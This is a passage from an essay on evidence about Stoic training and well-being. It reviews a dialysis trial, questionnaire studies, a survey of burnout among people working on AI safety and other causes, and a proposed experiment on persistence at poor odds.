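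A month after the course, average distress in the Stoic group had fallen from 15.2 to 10.2 on a 40-point scale, while in the control group it had risen from 13.7 to 15.2. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the benefit at 4.75 points, but their data were compatible with anything from 0.6 to 8.9. Patients' confidence in managing their illness also seemed to improve. This was significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.009) but not in the one named in the trial's registration (*p* = 0.08), to which the researchers rightly gave more weight.

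The patients knew which group they were in, and only the Stoic group had a weekly conversation with someone who took an interest in them. These conversations might explain much of the improvement, whatever their Stoic content. The trial also measured how confident patients felt about managing their illness, but not whether they kept to their diets or missed fewer treatments. It suggests that Stoic teaching can comfort people in a frightening situation they only partly control, but it doesn't show that they then do more to improve their chances.

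### Hiding one's feelings

In everyday English, a stoic is someone who puts up with pain without talking about it. Pathak, Wieten and Wheldon (*Stoic beliefs and health*, 2017) developed a questionnaire to measure this outlook and tested it on 390 adults. The questions cover beliefs that people should not feel strong emotions, talk about their problems, complain of pain or fear death. The researchers note that other studies have linked stoicism in this sense to delays in seeking help, inadequate treatment of pain, and suicide after economic stress.

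Researchers later gave the questionnaire to 1,307 students in the United States, New Zealand and Norway. Students with higher scores tended to report less happiness, life satisfaction and meaning in life. Reluctance to talk about problems was the part of the outlook most consistently linked to lower well-being. Acceptance of death did not show the same pattern. Because the students answered only once, researchers cannot tell whether reluctance to talk caused their unhappiness or resulted from it.

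Psychologists now usually separate this outlook from the philosophy. *The pitfalls of "toughing it out"* (2025), a review of research on cancer patients, calls it "pseudo-stoicism" and associates it with suppressed emotion and greater stress. LeBon, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 8,000 people in 116 countries for *The Development and Validation of the Stoic Attitudes and Behaviours Scale*. Those with more Stoic attitudes reported more flourishing and resilience and less anger. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dismantling Stoic Myths*, also link Stoic attitudes to psychological strengths and not to suppressing emotion. These are correlations too, and cheerful people may find Stoicism easier to agree with.

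The separation is also imperfect. A person who thinks, as Epictetus did, that misfortune need not distress her will score higher on both kinds of questionnaire. The important difference may be whether, when she is upset anyway, she examines the thought that upset her, as the courses teach, or keeps quiet about it. Stoic Week does not seem to have encouraged keeping quiet, since participants in 2019 became 12% less inclined to say that they boil inside and do not show it. If the researcher takes up Stoic exercises, she should still tell a friend or a doctor when she is frightened.

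### How people who work on these problems cope

In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey of people working on high-impact causes, including AI and animal welfare. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and most respondents were between 25 and 45.

Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically hard. Some 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had experienced some burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. Some 52% said these difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

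Those numbers are high, but people who struggle may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling, while people who had left the field because they were struggling were less likely to be asked. Without answers to the same questions from another group, such as hospital doctors, it is also hard to know how much of the strain comes from thinking about catastrophes and how much from doing a demanding job. The figures don't show how many respondents use Stoic ideas.

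Such ideas circulate in AI safety. In their collection of advice, Scammell and DivineMango call Sabien's essay "Stoic-flavored". They also describe a sense of well-being that would last even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero, which they consider a high ideal. The collection shows what people recommend to one another, but not how many follow the advice or what happens to their work.

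One survey respondent explained the guilt by saying that need is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work feels like enough. Under Sabien's standard of doing the best one can, this person could at least stop for the day. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, reports that some other respondents said starting on something concrete had made them less anxious. That would be a reason for a frightened person to begin before she feels calm, though people whom the work made more anxious may have given it up.

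Greenberg's advice about fear is expert opinion and goes beyond what the survey measured. He has studied more than a hundred self-help books and over twenty kinds of therapy, but Rodriguez says neither she nor Greenberg specialises in the mental health of people who work on existential risks. He thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that years of it damage their health and their work. Even an Olympic athlete who cared only about winning would rest. He suggests people imagine a dial for their fear and ask where they would set it. Rodriguez would turn hers far down, but not to zero.

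He is less dismissive of guilt. He grants that harsh self-criticism often gets results, and that people fear giving it up for that reason, but he thinks it does great psychological harm and may lead to burnout. He recommends first trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small projects. This is sensible advice for someone who works from duty, since she can keep the duty without punishing herself each evening.

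Greenberg also recommends acceptance without resignation. His example is a patient who will probably die, accepts the odds and does everything she can to improve them. Ruby drew much the same distinction, and it suits the researcher better than the Stoic idea that her death would be neither good nor bad. Greenberg adds that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident.

One of his warnings also applies to Stoic training. Therapists often ask an anxious person to weigh the evidence for her worry. This helps if she has decided from one unanswered text that a friend dislikes her, but it does little for someone who has already studied the evidence and still expects a catastrophe. The Stoic courses similarly ask people to question their judgments. It could help the researcher to question the thought that she is worthless because her experiment failed, but if she questioned her forecast every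 time it upset her, she might end up believing whatever upset her least.

### What a better study would measure

The training studies measured how people felt and how they saw themselves, but not whether they persisted longer with a cause that would probably fail, chose more useful work or stopped when they should. A calmer person might do better at all of this because she can bear to look at bad news, or worse because failure no longer troubles her enough to make her change a bad plan.

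Psychologists could test which is more common by randomly assigning people to a Stoic course or an ordinary stress-management course, with equal hours and attention from the teacher. Afterwards, everyone would earn money for a charity in ten-minute rounds. In each round, a participant could attempt a puzzle that people solve one time in twenty, which would earn the charity $100, or sort documents for a guaranteed $2. The puzzle is worth $5 a round on average, so she should choose it, although she has a 60% chance of earning nothing in ten rounds.

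After ten rounds, the experimenters would announce that the remaining puzzles are harder and that people solve only one in a hundred. An attempt would then be worth $1 on average, so a participant should switch to sorting documents. If the Stoic course only made people more stubborn, its graduates would do better than the others in the first half and worse in the second. If it made them give up more easily, the reverse would happen. If it helped them work usefully at poor odds, they would make better choices in both halves.

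Another set of puzzles could test the worry that people who sort problems by whether they can control them will give up too early. The experimenters would hide the odds and ask participants which puzzles were beyond them. If graduates of the Stoic course named more puzzles that they could have solved, the worry would have some support.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the trials so far. Suppose half of the people who took the ordinary course switched to sorting documents at the right time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among people who took the Stoic course, the psychologists would need about 170 people in each group. The two groups together would be more than six times the size of the dialysis trial.

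Because ten-minute puzzles can't show what happens to someone after three discouraging years, the psychologists would also need to follow people who work on causes they expect to lose, and record their forecasts at the start. Every six months, experts who did not know which course each person had taken would judge whether her project still had a plausible way of helping and whether a better one was open to her. The psychologists would count leaving a project that could no longer help for a more promising one as a success, although a study that measured only persistence would record it as quitting.
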